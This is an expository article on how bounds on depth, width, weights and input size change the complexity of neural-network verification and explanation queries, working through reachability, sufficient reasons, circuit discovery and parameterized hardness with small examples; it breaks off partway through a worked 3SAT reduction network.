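# How bounds on weights, depth and size affect the complexity of verifying and explaining neural networks

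## Networks, queries and the classes used to rank them

Verifying a neural network means proving that its output meets a requirement for every input in some set, for instance that no image close to a given photograph of a stop sign is labelled as anything else. Explaining a network means identifying the input features that determine an output or the neurons that produce it. Complexity theory classifies computational problems by the time or memory that any algorithm for them needs. Computer scientists state both tasks precisely as such problems, which lets them prove each task easy or hard. For unrestricted networks the problems are nearly always hard, but bounding the weights, the number of layers, the neurons per layer, the inputs or the size of the explanation can change this.

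### The network and its size

Most of this work uses the multilayer perceptron (MLP). *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives a definition that later authors have adopted. An MLP is a stack of layers in which each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, adds a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. Layer i computes the vector h⁽ⁱ⁾ = f⁽ⁱ⁾(h⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾W⁽ⁱ⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾), starting from the input h⁽⁰⁾ = x. Neurons inside the network use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, s), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves others unchanged. The single output neuron applies a step function, which is 1 if its sum is at least 0 and 0 otherwise, so the network is a yes/no classifier. Classifiers usually have a smooth output function during training, but afterwards only the side of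 the threshold matters, so using a step function instead doesn't change the classification.

Weights and biases are rational numbers, because a problem's input has to fit into finitely many bits. The encoding size is the number of those bits. Barceló and colleagues count log₂ p + log₂ q bits for a weight p/q and sum over all weights and biases. A weight of 1,000,000 therefore takes about 20 bits, and an algorithm that takes a million steps because of that weight takes exponential time relative to those 20 bits. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, instead define the size of a network as its number of neurons, so "polynomial in the size of the network" can mean different things in different papers when weights can be large.

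Papers also count layers differently. Barceló and colleagues count weight matrices, so their network with k layers has k − 1 hidden layers, which are the layers of neurons between input and output. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, count the input and output layers as well as the hidden ones, so the network they draw with "five layers" has three hidden layers. In the abstract of an earlier version, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), they wrote "just one layer" where the later abstract has a single hidden layer. A network with one hidden layer can therefore be described as having one, two or three layers. To avoid this ambiguity, depth from here on means the number of hidden layers.

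### Five queries on one small network

A network with three inputs and one hidden layer of two neurons is enough to show what each query involves:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- h₂ = max(0, x₃)
- z = h₁ + h₂ − 1, with output 1 if z ≥ 0 and output 0 otherwise

When every feature is 0 or 1, h₁ equals 1 only if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and h₂ equals x₃. The network therefore computes "(x₁ and x₂) or x₃". The given input below is (1, 1, 1), for which z and the output are both 1.

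*Reachability* is the basic verification query. Its input is a network and two lists of linear inequalities, one for the allowed inputs and one for the outputs of interest. The answer is "yes" if some allowed input leads to such an output. If the second list describes an undesired behaviour, a "no" proves safety. Sälzer and Lange allow real-valued inputs and use no final step function, so the relevant output here is z. Suppose x₁ and x₃ can be anywhere between 0 and ½, x₂ can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and we want to know whether z can reach 0. Neither hidden neuron can exceed ½, so z is never positive, but the input (½, 1, ½) gives exactly 0 and the answer is yes. If the features can only be 0 or 1, the same limits force x₁ and x₃ to be 0, so z is −1 and the answer is no. The query must therefore specify the input domain, and a result for one domain needs an argument before it applies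 to another.

*Minimum change required* is the problem of deciding, given a network, an input and a number k, whether changing at most k features of the input can change the output. From (1, 1, 1), each single flip leaves the output at 1, but flipping x₁ and x₃ together gives (0, 1, 0), where z is −1 and the output is 0. The answer is therefore no for k = 1 and yes for k = 2. The result can be used to explain a decision, since it shows how little would have had to be different for another outcome. It also measures how stable the decision is, and earlier work on decision diagrams called the same query "robustness".

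A *sufficient reason* is a set of features whose given values force the output, whatever values the other features take. For (1, 1, 1), the value x₃ = 1 is a sufficient reason by itself, since h₂ is then 1 and z cannot fall below 0. The pair x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 is another, but x₁ = 1 alone is not, because (1, 0, 0) has output 0. Checking a proposed sufficient reason and deciding whether one with at most k features exists are two queries of different difficulty. The pair x₁, x₂ is *minimal*, since removing either feature makes it insufficient, but it is not *minimum*, since x₃ alone is a smaller sufficient reason.

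Logicians call a sufficient reason an implicant. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper by Barceló and colleagues, pointed out that researchers who study Boolean functions have long called the same concept a "certificate", and complained that such duplication holds research back. Someone about to prove a theorem may find that it already exists under another name.

In *counting completions*, the answer is a number instead of yes or no. Some features are fixed, and the task is to count the settings of the remaining features that make the network output 1. With x₁ = 1 fixed, the network outputs 1 on (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) and 0 on (1, 0, 0), so the count is 3 out of 4. Dividing the count by the number of settings gives the probability that the network outputs 1 if the remaining features are independent fair coin flips, which is ¾ here.

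The *smallest sufficient circuit* query is about the inside of the network. Adolfi and colleagues define a circuit as a subset of the neurons, and a circuit is sufficient on an input if it gives the same output as the full network when all other neurons are deleted. Suppose only the hidden neurons h₁ and h₂ can be deleted. On (1, 1, 1), deleting either one gives z = 0 and the output is still 1, but deleting both gives z = −1 and the output changes. A smallest sufficient circuit for this input therefore has one hidden neuron, and there are two such circuits. If the circuit has to agree with the network on every input, both neurons are necessary, because deleting h₁ changes the output on (1, 1, 0) and deleting h₂ changes it on (0, 0, 1). A query about one given input is *local*, and a query about all inputs is *global*. The local and global versions of a query can have different answers, as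 here, and different complexity.

The queries with a number k in the input are the standard yes/no versions of a search for the smallest change, reason or circuit. Hardness results for these versions also apply to the search, because anyone who could find the smallest object efficiently could also compare its size with k.

### From P to #P

The class P contains the yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in time polynomial in the encoding size. Running a network on one input takes polynomial time, since it requires one multiplication and one addition per weight.

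NP contains the problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For minimum change required, the certificate is the changed input, which an algorithm checks by counting the differences from the original input, running the network and comparing the outputs. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be efficiently translated into it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Barceló and colleagues proved that minimum change required is NP-complete for MLPs. An algorithm that solved every instance in polynomial time would therefore prove P = NP, which hardly anyone expects. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so an algorithm may still answer quickly on many particular networks.

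Reachability is also NP-complete. To show that it is in NP, Sälzer and Lange use a certificate that records whether each ReLU neuron is active (its sum is at least 0) or inactive. Once this pattern is fixed, every neuron is a linear function and the whole query becomes a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. In the example, if h₁ and h₂ are both active, then z = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2, and the only point within the input limits that gives z ≥ 0 is (½, 1, ½). The other three patterns have no solution. An earlier proof by Katz and colleagues used the obvious certificate, the input itself, but Sälzer and Lange objected that the input consists of real numbers and the proof doesn't limit how many digits they need. Their own proof provides this limit, because a solvable linear program with rational coefficients has a solution with few digits. They conclude that the difficulty comes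 from the activation functions and not from the continuous inputs.

A problem is in coNP if its "no" answers have short certificates. Checking a sufficient reason for an MLP is coNP-complete. One completion with a different output is enough to refute a proposed reason, as (1, 0, 0) refuted x₁ = 1. If m features are free, there is in general no known way to confirm a reason without reasoning about all 2ᵐ completions.

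Finding a smallest sufficient reason involves deciding whether there is a set of at most k features such that, for all settings of the rest, the output stays the same. Problems of the form "there is … such that for all …", with a polynomial-time check at the end, form the class Σ₂ᵖ (read "sigma two p"). Equivalently, these are the problems that would be in NP if a subroutine could answer NP questions in a single step. Barceló and colleagues proved this query Σ₂ᵖ-complete for MLPs.

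The same pattern of quantifiers explains the complexity of the circuit queries. Checking a proposed local circuit takes only one run, on the given input, and Adolfi and colleagues found the local query with a size bound NP-complete. A global circuit has to match the network on all inputs, and the corresponding query is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Tool builders can translate an NP-complete query efficiently into satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment makes a logical formula true, and then use one of the good solvers that exist for it. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete query cannot be translated efficiently into a single SAT formula unless the two classes are equal, which theorists doubt.

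The class #P is the counterpart of NP for counting problems, where the answer is the number of certificates. Counting completions is #P-complete for MLPs. Theorists believe that difficulty increases at each step from P to NP to Σ₂ᵖ to #P, but no one has proved this for any of the steps.

### Decision diagrams, perceptrons and MLPs

Barceló and colleagues study the same questions for two simpler kinds of model, free binary decision diagrams (FBDDs) and perceptrons. An FBDD is a flowchart that tests one feature at a time and never tests the same feature twice on one path. Decision trees are a special case. A perceptron is an MLP without hidden layers, which makes it a weighted sum with a threshold.

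| Query | Decision diagrams (FBDDs) | Perceptrons | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | P | P | NP-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Perceptrons are easy in the first three rows because each feature contributes to the sum independently of the others. For example, weights (3, −5, −2), bias 0 and the input (1, 0, 1) give a sum of 1 and an output of 1. Flipping the first feature lowers the sum by 3, flipping the second lowers it by 5, and flipping the third raises it by 2. The best single change is therefore to flip the second feature, and the best k changes are always the top k in such a ranking. A sufficient reason can be checked by setting every free feature to its least favourable value and computing the sum once. With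 a hidden layer, the effect of one feature can depend on the others. In the small network above, flipping x₁ has no effect on the output when x₃ = 1 and can reverse it when x₃ = 0.

For decision diagrams, most queries in the table can be answered by working up from the leaves and storing at each node the smallest number of flips, or the number of accepted completions, for the part of the diagram below it. This method doesn't work for the smallest sufficient reason query, which is NP-complete even for decision trees. Counting accepted completions is hard for perceptrons only because their weights can have many digits.

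Barceló and colleagues use the table to compare interpretability. They call one class of models more interpretable than another, relative to a query, if the query falls into a lower complexity class for the first. By this definition, MLPs are never more interpretable than decision diagrams or perceptrons, and each of those two is more interpretable than the other in one row. They think it is worth studying how well this formal notion agrees with common opinion, and they do not claim that it is the right one. One NeurIPS reviewer noted that the paper links interpretability to complexity by definition, without arguing that the definition is adequate. Another gave a counterexample of sorts. A monotone DNF, which is a list of feature combinations any of which leads to "yes", is easy for a person to read, yet a smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard to find when the answer is "no". The table's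 entries are theorems and hold however "interpretable" is defined.

### Reductions

Nearly all the hardness results above are proved using reductions. A reduction efficiently translates instances of a problem already known to be hard into instances of the new problem while preserving the answer. A fast algorithm for the new problem would therefore also solve the hard one quickly. Translating the new problem into the hard one does not show that the new problem is hard.

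For minimum change required, Barceló and colleagues start from *vertex cover*, the problem of deciding whether a graph has a set of at most k vertices that touches every edge. They introduce one feature per vertex and write a formula that is true exactly when every edge has at least one endpoint with the value 1. Then they turn the formula into a network, with a small ReLU component for each logical operation. "Not" is max(0, 1 − x), "and" on n inputs is max(0, x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)), and "or" is a combination of the two. If the graph has at least one edge, the network outputs 0 on the all-zero input. Flipping at most k features can change that output to 1 exactly when the graph has a vertex cover of size at most k.

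For this formula, a single hidden layer is enough. Each edge between u and v gets a neuron max(0, 1 − u − v), which is 1 if the edge is uncovered and 0 if it is covered. The output neuron applies the step function to the negated sum of these neurons. For a path with vertices a, b, c and edges ab and bc, the all-zero input makes both neurons 1, so the negated sum is −2 and the output is 0. Flipping b alone makes both neurons 0, so the sum is 0 and the output is 1, as expected, since b covers both edges. The translation uses one neuron per edge, so it is polynomial.

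### Parameters

NP-hardness is defined in terms of the total size of the instance. Often some quantity in the instance is small in practice, such as the number k of changed features or the depth of the network. Parameterized complexity studies whether the rapid growth in running time can be confined to that quantity. Its two standard examples, both NP-complete, are vertex cover and *clique*, the problem of finding k vertices in a graph that are all adjacent to one another.

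An algorithm can decide whether a graph has a vertex cover of size at most k in time proportional to 2ᵏ times the size of the graph. It picks an uncovered edge, tries adding each endpoint to the cover, since at least one must be in it, and repeats this at most k times along each branch. A problem with parameter k is *fixed-parameter tractable* (FPT) if it has an algorithm with running time f(k) times a polynomial in the encoding size, where f can grow arbitrarily fast but the degree of the polynomial does not depend on k.

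For clique, the obvious method is to test every set of k vertices, which takes about nᵏ steps on a graph with n vertices. This is polynomial for each fixed k, but the degree rises with k. Problems with such algorithms form the class XP. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, the branching algorithm for vertex cover explores about a thousand possibilities, while the method for clique tests about 2.6 × 10²³ sets. Minimum change required is also in XP when k is the parameter, because an algorithm can try every set of at most k features.

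The standard assumption is that clique is not FPT, though this has not been proved. Clique is complete for a class called W[1], so under that assumption no *W[1]-hard* problem is FPT. W[1] is the first of a hierarchy of classes W[1], W[2] and so on. W[t] contains the problems that translate into asking whether a logical circuit of bounded depth, with at most t gates of unbounded fan-in on any path from input to output, accepts some assignment with exactly k ones. Theorists believe that each class is larger than the one before. Barceló and colleagues used a relative of this hierarchy to separate shallow from deep networks.

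A parameterized reduction may take time f(k) times a polynomial, and the new parameter must be at most some function of the old one. The usual reduction from clique to vertex cover fails this second condition. A graph with n vertices has a clique of size k exactly when its complement, the graph with edges precisely where the original has none, has a vertex cover of size n − k. This is a valid ordinary reduction, but n − k grows with the graph even when k does not, so the hardness of clique with respect to k does not pass to vertex cover. The reduction from vertex cover to minimum change required shows NP-hardness, but it cannot show W[1]-hardness with respect to k because vertex cover is FPT.

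*NP-hardness at a constant value* is worse than W[1]-hardness, and means that the problem remains NP-hard with the parameter fixed to one number. Depth is such a parameter for minimum change required, since the construction with one neuron per edge has a single hidden layer for every graph. FPT and XP algorithms both run in polynomial time once the parameter is fixed, so neither can exist for depth alone unless P = NP. A W[1]-hard problem may still have an XP algorithm, as clique does.

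Results about networks often involve several parameters at once. If a query is FPT for one set of parameters, it is also FPT for every superset, because the same algorithm still meets the time bound. W[1]-hardness carries over from a set to its subsets, because an FPT algorithm for a subset would also work for the full set. NP-hardness that holds when every parameter in a set is constant also carries over to subsets.

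The results of Adolfi and colleagues include an example of each. They proved that the sufficient-circuit query is W[1]-hard when parameterized jointly by a set that includes the network's depth, number of inputs, number of outputs, largest weight and largest bias, and the circuit's size. The query is therefore also W[1]-hard for depth alone, for weights alone, and for any other selection from the set. For the local form of circuit robustness, where the question is whether the output stays the same when any k or fewer neurons in a given set H are removed, they found an FPT algorithm with the size of H as the only parameter. The query therefore remains FPT when the number of inputs is added as a second parameter.

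The converse of each fact is false. Clique is W[1]-hard with respect to k, but it becomes FPT if d, the largest number of neighbours of any vertex, is also a parameter. A clique consists of one vertex and some of its neighbours, so it is enough to try at most 2ᵈ sets for each vertex. Similarly, proving that a query is hard with respect to depth does not settle whether it is hard when depth and width are both small. A hardness result is stronger when it holds for a larger set of parameters, while an algorithm is stronger when it needs fewer of them to be small.

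## Bounds that make a query easy by brute force

Some parameters make a query fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) only because an algorithm can try every possibility when they are small. Such a bound is *vacuous*. The running time meets the definition of FPT, but the algorithm doesn't use any of the network's structure, and the result doesn't show how to avoid the search.

### Why something has to grow

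Complexity theory classifies infinite families of instances, and one fixed network with one question about it is a single instance. Either a program that always prints "yes" or a program that always prints "no" solves it, so it makes no sense to call the verification of one particular trained network NP-hard. A hardness result concerns all networks of some kind and describes how the work grows with instance size.

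A finite collection of networks is no different. Suppose that depth, width and the number of digits per weight all have a limit. The small three-input network from the previous section has eight weights and three biases. If each of these 11 numbers takes 8 bits, there are 2⁸⁸ networks of that shape, or about 3 × 10²⁶. Each has only eight Boolean inputs, and a query about at most k features has only a few values of k to consider. An algorithm could therefore contain a table with all the answers and look up the right one in constant time. Nobody could compute or store this table, but membership in P only requires that an algorithm exists. (For reachability, the linear inequalities are also part of the instance, so the table is finite only if they have a maximum length too.)

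A meaningful result therefore has to leave some quantity unbounded. The reduction from vertex cover to minimum change required uses only one hidden layer, weights of −1 and 0, and biases of 0 and 1, but the numbers of inputs and hidden neurons grow with the graph.

### Listing subcircuits

A weaker restriction limits only the number of neurons, n, and leaves the weights free. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the local sufficient-circuit query is fixed-parameter tractable in n. Their algorithm generates every subcircuit, runs it on the given input and compares its output with that of the full network. There are 2ⁿ subsets of the neurons and each run takes polynomial time, so the total time is 2ⁿ times a polynomial. For the global query, the algorithm repeats the comparison on every Boolean input. The input neurons are among the n neurons, so there are at most 2ⁿ inputs, and the total time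 is at most 4ⁿ times a polynomial.

Limiting depth and width together has the same effect, because a network with d hidden layers and width w has at most (d + 2) × w neurons, including the input and output layers. Limiting the width alone doesn't limit the number of subcircuits, because a narrow network can have any number of layers. The theorems on sufficient circuits don't settle that case.

A network with four layers of five neurons each, including the input and output layers, has 20 neurons and 2²⁰ subsets of neurons, or about a million. Testing them all at a billion per second takes about a millisecond. With twelve layers of five neurons, the network has 60 neurons and the search takes 36 years. With twelve layers of 3,072 neurons, it has 36,864 neurons, and the number of subsets, 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴, has 11,098 digits. A sufficient circuit has to keep all input and output neurons, so the search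 only needs to consider subsets of the hidden neurons. This leaves 1,024 candidates in the smallest network but still 2³⁰⁷²⁰ in the largest.

The query counts as fixed-parameter tractable for all three networks, but this is of no use to someone with 36,864 neurons.

Limiting the number of neurons does not limit the number of digits in the weights. Four fully connected layers of five neurons have 75 weights, and each can have any number of digits, so there are infinitely many such networks and a lookup table cannot cover them all. Enumeration still works because longer weights only slow each run by a factor polynomial in the number of digits.

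Brute force can be useful when the query itself limits the number of cases to check. The algorithm for local circuit robustness, whose parameter is the size of a given set H of neurons, removes each subset of H with at most k neurons and checks whether the output changes. For the global version, Adolfi and colleagues prove fixed-parameter tractability when the parameters are the size of H and the number of inputs, since the algorithm has to test each removal on every Boolean input. If an analyst suspects that 15 particular neurons are redundant on one input, there are at most 32,768 subsets to try, however large the rest of the network is. The analyst chooses H and can keep it small in practice even when the trained network has too many neurons for their total number to be a useful parameter.

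### Listing Boolean inputs

A network with m features, each 0 or 1, has 2ᵐ possible inputs. An algorithm can run the network on all of them and write the outputs in a truth table. For minimum change required, it looks for the nearest row with a different output. For counting completions, it counts the matching rows with output 1. For reachability over Boolean inputs, it checks each row against the inequalities.

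Finding the smallest sufficient reason takes more work, because the algorithm has to try sets of features and test every completion of each set. In each test, a feature either belongs to the proposed reason, is free with the value 0, or is free with the value 1, so there are at most 3ᵐ combinations. With 20 features, the truth table has about a million rows, and there are at most about 3.5 billion combinations. A 28-by-28 black-and-white image has 784 features, one per pixel, and its truth table alone has about 10²³⁶ rows.

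This argument uses only one fact about neural networks, that running one takes polynomial time. The same algorithm would work for a network with a hundred layers, a decision diagram or any other fast program with Boolean inputs. A theorem whose parameters include the number of Boolean inputs therefore cannot show that shallow networks or small weights make input queries easier.

Adolfi and colleagues also find that the smallest sufficient reason query is fixed-parameter tractable when width is the only parameter. This is because they include the input layer when measuring width, so a network of width w has at most w inputs, and its truth table is again small. The conclusion doesn't follow if width is measured only over the hidden layers, since a narrow network could then have any number of inputs.

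Limiting the number of inputs has much less effect on circuit queries, because the number of hidden neurons can still grow. Adolfi and colleagues' reduction from clique uses networks with a single input neuron. The global query then concerns only two possible inputs, 0 and 1, but it is still NP-hard because of the difficulty of selecting the neurons.

This difference comes from what each query quantifies over. If the number of input features is constant, an algorithm can check the "for all" part of the global circuit query by running the network on every possible input. The query then drops from Σ₂ᵖ-complete only to NP-complete, because the algorithm must still choose the neurons. In the smallest sufficient reason query, both the choice of a set and the "for all" part concern features, so limiting the number of features removes both difficulties.

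None of this applies directly to real-valued inputs, because even a single real feature has infinitely many values and a truth table cannot list them all.

### Listing on/off patterns

When inputs are real-valued, an algorithm can decide reachability by trying every on/off pattern of the ReLU neurons. A network with r ReLU neurons has 2ʳ patterns, and fixing one reduces the query to a linear program of polynomial size, as in the proof that reachability is in NP. Sälzer and Lange conclude that reachability takes polynomial time if the number of neurons with piecewise linear activations is bounded by a constant. The enumeration also makes the query fixed-parameter tractable with r as the parameter.

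A piecewise linear activation consists of straight pieces. ReLU has two and the identity function has one, so identity neurons add no patterns. If every activation has p pieces, there are pʳ patterns. Twenty ReLU neurons require about a million linear programs, while 20 neurons with three pieces each require about 3.5 billion.

A linear program can require a sum to be at most some number, but not strictly less than it. This doesn't matter for ReLU, because both pieces have the value 0 where they meet. Sälzer and Lange also allow activations that jump from one piece to the next, and for these it matters which piece contains the boundary point. They therefore add an extra variable to the upper limit of each piece and minimise these variables. A solution in which all of them are negative satisfies the strict inequalities.

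The number of inputs, the list of inequalities and the digits of the weights can all grow without affecting this argument, but the inputs must be real-valued. If the features can only be 0 or 1, each pattern leaves an integer program instead of a linear one. Adolfi and colleagues mention this pair as a case where continuity matters, since linear programming is in P and 0-1 integer programming is NP-complete. Over Boolean inputs, the inequalities in a reachability query can express an integer program by themselves, so the query is NP-hard even for a network without ReLU neurons, and listing patterns does not help.

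An algorithm can sometimes avoid trying every pattern. Sälzer and Lange describe how to translate reachability into mixed-integer linear programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU neuron gets a switch variable that is 0 if the neuron is active and 1 if it is inactive. The translation also needs upper and lower limits on each neuron's weighted sum, and in general these exist only if the query restricts every input to a bounded range.

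These limits can settle some switches in advance. In the earlier reachability example, x₁ and x₃ lie between 0 and ½, and x₂ lies between 0 and 1. The sum for h₁ is x₁ + x₂ − 1, which lies between −1 and ½, so h₁ can be active or inactive. The sum for h₂ is x₃, which is never negative, so h₂ is always active, and only two of the four patterns remain. If the allowed inputs form a small region around one image, such simple limits may settle many neurons even in a large network. The number of undecided neurons is then a better parameter than the total number of neurons, although the method still enumerates patterns.

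| Quantity with a limit | What the algorithm lists | Number of candidates | Work per candidate | What can still grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons, n | Subcircuits | 2ⁿ | One run (local) or up to 2ⁿ runs (global) | Digits of the weights |
| Boolean inputs, m | Inputs | 2ᵐ | One run | Depth, hidden neurons, digits of the weights |
| ReLU neurons, r, with real inputs | On/off patterns | 2ʳ | One linear program | Inputs, inequalities, digits of the weights |

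### Parameters left out of hardness results

Adolfi and colleagues tabulate seven parameters, with separate entries for the given network and the requested circuit: number of layers, maximum layer width, total number of neurons, number of input neurons, number of output neurons, maximum weight and maximum bias. They also note that the total number of neurons is at most depth times width.

In a footnote to this row, Adolfi and colleagues explain that they avoid some parameters because these bound the size of the input and so make problems "vacuously" tractable. "Size of the input" fits their own measure, which counts neurons. It is not quite right for encoding size, since limiting the number of neurons does not limit the number of digits in the weights. The enumeration makes the query tractable under either measure.

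Their hardness theorems follow this policy. The next table shows which features of the given network are parameters in the theorems on sufficient circuits and sufficient reasons.

| Feature of the given network | Sufficient circuit | Smallest sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Included | Included |
| Width | Left out | Left out |
| Total number of neurons | Left out | Left out |
| Number of input neurons | Included | Left out |
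| Number of output neurons | Included | Included |
| Largest weight | Included | Included |
| Largest bias | Included | Included |

The two columns differ only in whether they include the number of inputs as a parameter. The hardness theorem for sufficient reasons has to leave it out. When the number of inputs is a parameter, the truth-table algorithm runs in FPT time, so W[1]-hardness would contradict the standard assumption that FPT ≠ W[1]. The theorem for sufficient circuits faces no such obstacle, and including the number of inputs makes it stronger. The circuit set must leave out width because it includes depth, and the two together bound the number of neurons.

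A hardness theorem can leave out a parameter even when the brute-force argument does not apply to it. The parameter sets that Adolfi and colleagues use for circuit clamping and circuit patching, two queries about replacing the values of selected neurons, also omit the number of inputs. But the candidates in these queries are sets of neurons, and a network with few inputs can have any number of neurons, so the truth-table argument gives no algorithm. When a parameter is missing, a reader has to check whether enumeration explains the omission or the proof doesn't cover that case.

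The theorem on sufficient circuits also includes all seven features of the requested circuit as parameters, including its number of neurons. Bounding this number does not make the search trivial, because a small circuit can lie anywhere in a large network. A network with 36,864 neurons has about 1.3 × 10³⁹ sets of ten neurons, and larger networks have more. Trying every set of at most u neurons in a network of n neurons takes roughly nᵘ runs, which gives an XP algorithm but not an FPT one.

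Vacuous parameters can also distort a count of results. The sufficient-reason query has eight parameters: the seven features of the network and the size k of the reason. Adolfi and colleagues determine the query's status for all 255 non-empty selections of these parameters. The query is fixed-parameter tractable for 224 selections and W[1]-hard for the other 31. But each of the 224 contains the width, the total number of neurons or the number of inputs, and all of them rely on the same enumeration of Boolean inputs. The 31 hard selections are the non-empty selections from depth, number of outputs, largest weight, largest bias and k.

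### A test for a proposed bound

A proposed bound can be tested by fixing its parameters at some number, say 10, and letting everything else grow. If the number of candidates to search stays below a fixed limit and each takes polynomial time to check, the bound is vacuous. Depending on the query, the candidates may be sets of features, sets of neurons, whole inputs or on/off patterns.

For the minimum change required query, a limit of ten hidden layers and a restriction to weights of −1, 0 and 1 both pass this test, because the number of features can still grow. A limit of ten Boolean inputs fails for the sufficient reason query, where there are at most 1,024 input vectors to check, but passes for global sufficient circuits. For reachability with real inputs, a limit of ten hidden layers with ten neurons each fails, because 100 ReLU neurons have at most 2¹⁰⁰ activation patterns, a bound that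 doesn't depend on the instance. Checking them all could still mean solving about 10³⁰ linear programs, which is far too many in practice.

A query can pass the test and still be easy. Adolfi and colleagues warn against inferring intractability from a large search space, and give as a counterexample the minimum spanning tree problem, which asks for the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all points of a graph. The number of possible trees is exponential, yet fast algorithms find the best one. The minimum change required query is similar for perceptrons, because ranking the features by their effect on the sum replaces a search through all sets of features.

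An FPT algorithm is most informative when fixing the parameter still leaves the number of candidate solutions unbounded. In vertex cover, for example, the number of possible covers of size k grows with the graph, but the branching algorithm explores at most 2^k branches.

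## Proving verification hard for very simple networks

Reachability can still be hard when depth or the size of the weights is limited. The proof uses networks that encode logical formulas. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented a verification program and tried it on 45 networks from a prototype collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. In an appendix, they argued that reachability is NP-complete, so users should expect the program to be slow in the worst case. Sälzer and Lange don't doubt the claim, but they found gaps in both halves of the proof, the one showing that reachability is in NP and the one showing that it is NP-hard.

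### Two gaps in the 2017 proof

Katz and colleagues prove membership in NP by using the input vector as the certificate, without limiting how many digits it needs. Even a rational solution might need too many digits for a certificate of polynomial length. If neurons could multiply, n of them could square ½ repeatedly to produce 2^(−2ⁿ). The query could then require an input to equal this number, which has 2ⁿ binary digits. ReLU neurons cannot multiply two variables, so this example does not arise, but a complete proof has to exclude every case where the certificate would be too long.

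The other half is a reduction from *3SAT*. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. Deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause is NP-complete. The reduction has one network input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

The difficulty is that the inputs are real numbers. If 0 and 1 both satisfy the linear inequalities on an input, so does every number between them, so the network itself has to exclude ½. Katz and colleagues therefore attach a small subnetwork, or *gadget*, to every input x. It computes max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a small ε, and the query requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. They claim that a value of x in [0, 1] meets this condition only if it is at most ε away from 0 or 1.

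In fact every x between 0 and 1 meets it. Sälzer and Lange give the counterexample x = 2ε, where the gadget outputs 0. The error breaks the reduction. For example, the formula with all eight possible clauses on three variables, one for each choice of negations, is unsatisfiable because every assignment violates exactly one clause. But if all three inputs are ½, every literal is also ½, so the literals in each clause add up to 3/2 and the network treats all eight clauses as satisfied. The answer to the reachability query is then "yes" when it should be "no". The same input gives "yes" for every 3SAT formula.

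Katz and colleagues repaired the gadget in a 2021 extended version by requiring an output of at least ε/2. Sälzer and Lange point out that this version still does not bound the digits of the input.

### Why a short certificate exists

Sälzer and Lange's certificate is the on/off pattern of the ReLU neurons, which turns the query into a linear program. Their 2021 paper, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, has the simplest form of the argument. Let s be the weighted sum of a ReLU neuron, including its bias, and let v be its output. For each neuron, the checking algorithm replaces the equation v = max(0, s) with linear conditions:

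- for an active neuron, s ≥ 0 and v = s
- for an inactive neuron, s ≤ 0 and v = 0

The size of the resulting linear program is proportional to that of the query. A solution assigns every neuron the value that the network computes for it on the corresponding input. Conversely, if an input makes the answer to the query "yes", running the network on it gives a pattern whose linear program has a solution. A neuron with s = 0 can be assigned to either case, because v is 0 in both.

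This also fills the gap in the original proof. If a linear program has a solution, we can find one by treating some of the constraints as equations and setting any remaining free variables to 0. Cramer's rule then expresses each value as a ratio of two determinants, each with a number of digits polynomial in the size of the program. A suitably chosen input is therefore a valid certificate.

Sälzer and Lange conclude that reachability stays in NP even when the conditions are arbitrary Boolean combinations of linear inequalities. The argument extends to these conditions because the certificate can record which alternative of an "or" holds, and an algorithm can rewrite negated inequalities as strict ones.

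It does rely on piecewise linear activations and on a network that is written out in full. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies a small network that is applied to its own output up to T times. If T is written in binary, a few digits can describe an exponentially long computation. The paper proves that reachability is then complete for NEXP, the analogue of NP with exponential instead of polynomial time. If the number of repetitions is unlimited, no algorithm can decide reachability.

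### The reduction on a formula with two clauses

Sälzer and Lange keep three of the original gadgets and replace the fourth:

| Gadget | What it computes | Property used in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| not | 1 − x | Swaps 0 and 1 |
| or | 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) | On inputs from {0, 1}: 0 if all are 0, otherwise 1 |
| and | c₁ + … + cₘ | On inputs from {0, 1}: m only if all are 1 |
| bool | max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½ | 0 only if x is 0 or 1 |

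The new bool gadget equals |x − ½| − ½. Its output is negative between 0 and 1, positive outside that interval, and 0 only at the two endpoints, so requiring an output of exactly 0 restricts x to the two truth values.

The network for the formula (X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃) has the following neurons, and all weights not listed are 0.

First hidden layer:

- p₁ = x₁, p₂ = x₂, p₃ = x₃
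- q₁ = 1 − x₁, q₃ = 1 − x₃
- aᵢ = max(0, ½ − xᵢ) and bᵢ = max(0, xᵢ − ½), for i = 1, 2, 3

Second hidden layer:

- r₁ = max(0, 1 − p₁ − p₂ − p₃)
- r₂ = max(0, 1 − q₁ − p₂ − q₃)
- sᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢ − ½, for i = 1, 2, 3

Third hidden layer:

- c₁ = 1 − r₁, c₂ = 1 − r₂
- tᵢ = sᵢ, for i = 1, 2, 3

Output layer:

- y = c₁ + c₂
- zᵢ = tᵢ, for i = 1, 2, 3

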